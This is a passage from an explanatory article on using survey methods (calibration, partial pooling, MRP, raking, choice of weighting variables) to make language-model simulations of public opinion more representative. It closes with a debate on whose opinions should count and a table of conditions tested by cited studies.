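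2. Pair each estimated percentage with the real one. If the model estimates that 60% trust doctors "a lot" and the real figure is 25%, that is one pair.
3. Fit a regression that converts estimated percentages into real ones.
4. Apply it to the model's estimates for new questions, and rescale the results to add up to 100%.

The tests covered 15 models and 92 questions from three surveys about science, American politics and moral values. Calibration raised the alignment score in 94.8% of settings, and the average gain was 16.3 percentage points. One to ten labelled cases, each giving one group's full set of percentages for one question, were often enough to come close to the lowest error. Calibration also gave more consistent improvement than putting examples in the prompt.

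Part of the gain came from spreading out answers that were too concentrated. For the five main models, when the prompt named no group, calibration raised the average score of written percentages from 80.1 to 85.1. When the researchers asked for a single answer several times and counted the results, calibration raised the score from 64.0 to 84.6. On the World Values Survey, 9 of the 15 combinations of model and method ended up with the same score, 80.3. Different models are unlikely to agree so closely by chance. The regression may have assigned nearly the same share to every option, whatever the model had estimated. This can raise the score, just as hedging did for Mongolia.

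The regression also corrects each percentage separately, so if a model estimates 20% for each of two answers, both get the same corrected figure, even if the real shares are 50% and 10%.

Calibration helped some regions and hurt others. These are the average scores of the five models' written percentages on the science survey:

| Region | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Central Africa | 69.7 | 81.1 |
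| South America | 73.3 | 83.9 |
| Northern Europe | 86.2 | 84.1 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 85.6 | 82.6 |

Each region had only four to six test cases, so the individual figures are uncertain. But one would expect this pattern from using a single regression for every group, since it corrects the typical error and overcorrects groups the model already described well. Kambhatla and colleagues suspect a separate regression for each group would do better, but they did not test this.

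### Empty and thin strata

Weighting cannot represent a group that has no respondents. Dividing a population by sex, four age groups and three levels of education gives 24 cells, so a prompt with ten examples leaves at least 14 of them empty. Longer prompts fill the empty cells slowly, because a prompt whose examples match the population needs 100 examples to include one from a cell with 1% of the people.

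A group can also appear to be represented when part of it is missing. Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, compared simulated and real Koreans' use of services such as YouTube and messaging apps. The simulated "teens" were all 19, because the set of personas included nobody younger, while the real survey's teenage group ranged from 10 to 19. One model's estimates differed from the answers of real 19-year-olds by an average of 7.5 points and from those of the whole group by 11.8 points. Reweighting could have given the 19-year-olds more weight but could not have added the missing younger teenagers.

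Pollsters handle thin cells with partial pooling, which combines a cell's own answers with information from other cells. A simple version is

estimate for a cell = (y + κp) / (n + κ)

where y of the cell's n respondents approve, p is the approval rate across all cells, and κ sets how strongly the estimate moves toward p. Suppose overall approval is 55% and κ is 10. A cell with two respondents who both approve gets an estimate of 62.5% instead of 100%. A cell with 200 respondents, 160 of whom approve, gets 79%, close to its own 80%. An empty cell gets 55%. The formula resembles the one for a model's prior, but here the analyst estimates κ from how much the cells differ.

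Multilevel regression with post-stratification, or MRP, also uses what the cells have in common. For cells defined by sex and age, Kim's version is

log odds of cell j = α + β × sex + u(age)

The regression estimates the effects of sex and age from all the cells together, and it pulls the age effects toward zero when the data provide little evidence of a difference. The analyst then weights the estimated cell averages by their population shares, as in ordinary post-stratification.

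The same idea works for other traits. Suppose 80% of young urban people, 60% of older urban people and 50% of young rural people approve, and the survey contains no older rural people. Among urban people, being older lowers the log odds of approval by 0.98. Applying the same difference to rural people gives an estimate of 27% for older rural people. A multilevel regression would usually give a less extreme estimate because it would shrink the age difference.

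Kim tested this by hiding one of 14 cells at a time. MRP's average error for the hidden cell was 11.1 points with 50 respondents in the other cells and 4.6 points with 800. Using a language model's simulated answers as a fixed starting point gave an error of 14.4 points with either number of respondents. The starting point for the hidden cell had no link to the other cells, so data from them could not improve it.

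MRP can give a wrong estimate with a narrow interval for a cell that doesn't follow the general pattern. When no cells were hidden, its 95% intervals contained the real figure only 86% of the time with 50 respondents and 82% with 800. More data narrowed the intervals without removing the errors caused by the model's assumptions.

It is unclear whether language models do anything like partial pooling with the examples in a prompt. A model can always give an answer for a missing group, but that answer may come from its training, unchanged by the examples, like the fixed starting point in Kim's study. Simmons and Savinov's results for GPT-3.5 are consistent with this, because examples from other groups barely reduced the error for most racial minorities. A researcher could test newer models by leaving one group out of the prompt and adding more examples from the others. If the model pools information,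 its error for the missing group should fall.

It is safer to pool outside the prompt. The researcher can use MRP to estimate opinion percentages for each cell and put them in the prompt, in the same format as the country percentages tested earlier. The language model then only has to infer opinion on the new question.

Another option is to reverse the roles and put the language model's answers into the regression:

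log odds of cell j = α + β × sex + u(age) + γ × (sⱼ − s̄)

Here sⱼ is the log odds of the language model's answer for the cell, s̄ is the average over all cells, and the human data determine γ. If the language model's answers are useless, γ should be near zero, which leaves ordinary MRP. Answers that are too high everywhere but rank the cells correctly can still help.

Kim found that answers simulated by Google's Gemini reduced the error for hidden cells by 2.8 points (from 11.1 to 8.3) with 50 respondents, and by 0.9 points with 800. Answers from another model, EXAONE, helped much less. Kim designed this method after seeing the other results, and media habits may be easier to predict than moral judgments. The test also hid only one cell at a time, so people of the same age but the other sex were always in the sample.

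### Traits in combination

Balancing a prompt one trait at a time, like raking, can leave combinations of traits in the wrong proportions. The next table describes a hypothetical population, half urban and half young, and a prompt with equal numbers of examples from each combination of the two traits.

| Cell | Population | Prompt | Approval, case 1 | Approval, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young urban | 40% | 25% | 80% | 80% |
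| Older urban | 10% | 25% | 60% | 50% |
| Young rural | 10% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Older rural | 40% | 25% | 30% | 50% |

In the first case, being older lowers approval by 20 points in both places, and the prompt and the population both average 55% approval. In the second case, only young urban people have a different approval rate from everyone else, and the population averages 62% while the prompt averages 57.5%. Matching the separate totals is enough when the effects of the traits add up, but it may fail when opinion depends on a combination of traits.

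The difference can change the estimate. When Ben-Michael and colleagues reweighted the 2016 Pew poll, raking on eight traits put the Republican vote at 42.5%, while full post-stratification on four simplified traits put it at 47.5%. Their own method matches the total for each trait exactly and combinations of traits as closely as possible. The closer match lowered the effective sample size from 1,431 to 1,099. A researcher could choose prompt examples by the same rule, but a set of 20 leaves little room to match many combinations.

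Population figures for combinations of traits may not exist either. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) notes that large public datasets such as the US census mostly report traits separately. *Survey Statistics* describes a workaround that estimates the missing combinations from the survey and then shifts the estimates until their total matches a known population figure.

A model can also match a group's opinions on each question while getting the connections between those opinions wrong. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, answer 193 World Values Survey questions as ten different groups. One was to describe the group in the prompt. The other was to use OpinionGPT, an existing set of versions of the model, each trained on posts from Reddit forums associated with one group.

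The trained versions were closer than the prompted model to the real answers on single questions, but they were worse at reproducing the relationships between questions, and neither reproduced them well. The researchers calculated how the groups' average answers to each pair of questions were related, then compared the simulated pattern with the human one. The prompted model's pattern had a correlation of 0.16 with the human pattern, and the trained versions' had 0.09. Two random halves of the human survey had a correlation of 0.999. When the researchers combined the questions into 12 topics, the correlation with the human pattern was 0.24 for the prompted model and −0.02 for the trained versions. These results come from only ten groups and one small model, so larger models may do better.

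Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey, an American poll, on 52 attitude questions. The simulated people's opinions were substantially more closely related to one another than real people's were. This is consistent with Bang and colleagues' finding that their simulated respondents were excessively loyal to their parties.

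Errors in how opinions are related matter more for a prompt than for a survey. The average answer to a survey question doesn't depend on how answers to different questions are related, but a model that infers a new opinion from examples does depend on those relationships. Suppose half of a population supports policy A and half supports policy B. Of those who support A, 80% support B, compared with 20% of those who oppose A. If 70% of the people in a prompt support A, the best estimate of their support for B is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20%, or 62%. A model that treats the policies as unrelated would give 50%, and one that assumes everyone supports both policies or neither would give 70%. All three ways of relating the policies are consistent with half the population supporting each one.

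### Strata unrelated to the answer

Balancing a sample on more traits can make an estimate worse. Little and Vartivarian (2005) show in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?* that the effect of weighting depends on how strongly the traits are related to who responds and to what they answer.

| | Traits weakly related to the answer | Traits strongly related to the answer |
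|---|---|---|
| **Traits weakly related to response** | Little change in bias or variance | Little change in bias, lower variance |
| **Traits strongly related to response** | Little change in bias, higher variance | Lower bias, lower variance |

Weighting does harm in the lower-left cell. If urban and rural people have the same opinion on a policy, a sample with too many urban people is already unbiased. Weighting the earlier sample of 80 urban and 20 rural respondents would reduce its effective size from 100 to 64 without correcting any bias.

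The right-hand column shows that weighting can increase precision, contrary to the common belief that weighting always reduces it. Even a sample without systematic nonresponse will contain slightly too many people from some groups by chance. If opinions differ between groups, correcting the groups' shares removes some of the random error.

In Little and Vartivarian's simulations, 400 people received a survey and about half replied. When the trait used for weighting strongly predicted both response and the answer, weighting cut the typical error from 7.02 to 1.06, on a variable with an average of about 26. When the trait predicted response but was unrelated to the answer, weighting increased the error from 1.07 to 1.66. They conclude that a weighting variable should above all predict the answer, and that predicting who responds is useful but secondary.

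Researchers often balance prompts by sex, age or race because official statistics cover these traits, but whether the traits predict a moral judgment depends on the question. Religion probably predicts views on assisted dying better than age does, and living in a rural area may predict views on a farm tax but not on lying to a friend. Taday Morocho and colleagues found that describing a respondent's traits made little difference to accuracy on most questions. The traits may have had little to do with the answers, or the models may have used them badly.

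Pollsters usually apply one set of weights to a whole survey for convenience. Little and Vartivarian also tried using the estimated error to decide whether to weight each question, and this performed best overall of the three approaches they compared. Adjusting for each question is easy to do in a prompt, because a researcher can select different examples each time.

### Whose opinions should count

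Pollsters correct their estimates toward a fact about a named population, such as how American adults intend to vote. With a moral question, the researcher has to choose the population, and that choice can determine the answer. The urban and rural approval rates from the survey example give a different correct figure for each population. In a country that is half rural, approval is 55%. If 90% of a chatbot's users are urban, approval among its users is 67%. If 80% of the people the policy affects are rural, approval among them is 46%, so most of them do not approve.

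Williams and colleagues note that the World Values Survey, which supplies the answers, grew out of a European project and carries Western assumptions in its questions. They treat it as a culturally specific benchmark.

After choosing a population, the researcher still has to decide how the model should answer when that population is divided. Distributional pluralism is the view that a model's answers should vary as people's answers do. On this view, if 55% of people approve, the model should either approve 55% of the time or report the split.

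Supporters of proportional answers start from the fact that informed and reasonable people disagree about many moral questions, and no neutral authority can settle them. A company that trains its model to give one answer takes a side on behalf of everyone who uses it, and may influence millions of people at once. Williams and colleagues warn that aligning models with a single conception of human values risks pushing minority views aside. Proportional answers keep those views visible and, like a vote, give each person equal standing without implying that the majority is right.

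Opponents reply that a view's popularity does not show whether it is correct. Large majorities have accepted slavery and denied women the vote, and a model that matched opinion at the time would have repeated those judgments. Someone who asks whether to report a dishonest colleague wants good reasons and sound advice. A model that gives opposite verdicts to two people in the same situation, only because opinion is divided, gives at least one of them bad advice. Some opponents accept that morality depends on human attitudes but object to using quick survey answers. They would give more weight to the views people hold after learning the facts and hearing the other side.

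Pluralists can answer that a developer's judgment is no less fallible than the public's, and that fewer people have a say in it. They can also restrict proportional answers to questions on which reasonable people disagree. Their opponents think this concedes the main point, because someone still has to decide which disagreements are reasonable, and can't do so by survey.

Much of the dispute depends on whether the model is describing opinion or giving a verdict. Post-stratification can make a factual claim such as "In this country, 55% of people approve of the policy" more accurate. Balanced examples can also make a verdict such as "The policy is right" more representative, but without a further premise that connects approval with rightness, that is no evidence that the verdict is more correct.

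### The conditions and their tests

| Condition | Case that tests it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model is right about each group | Swiss parliamentarians | Error of 19.8 points on one statement, despite a perfect sample |
| Every group is in the sample | Kim's simulated teenagers | Error of 11.8 points, which reweighting could not repair |
| Combinations of traits match the population | Ben-Michael and colleagues' reweighted 2016 poll | Two ways of weighting differed by 5 points |
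| Opinions are related as they are among real people | Williams and colleagues' ten groups | Correlation with the human pattern of 0.24 at most |
| The strata predict the answer | Little and Vartivarian's simulations | Weighting on an unrelated trait raised the error by 55% |
| People who answer resemble those who don't, within each group | Missing answers in Pew surveys | Methods that learned from skewed answers reproduced the skew |
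| Each example counts according to its weight | Coin flips | By the fitted discounts, the last five of ten examples had 61% to over 99% of the weight |
| Groups combine by simple averaging | Several tasks mixed in one prompt | Large models favoured some tasks; averaging separate outputs avoids the problem |
| Examples can outweigh the prior | Base and post-trained models on steering tasks | Post-training lowered accuracy in 35 comparisons and raised it in 7 |
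| The prompt links groups and labels only as the population does | Medical images | Artificial links produced gaps of up to about 30 points |
| The target population is the right one | None | A moral choice that an experiment can inform but not settle |
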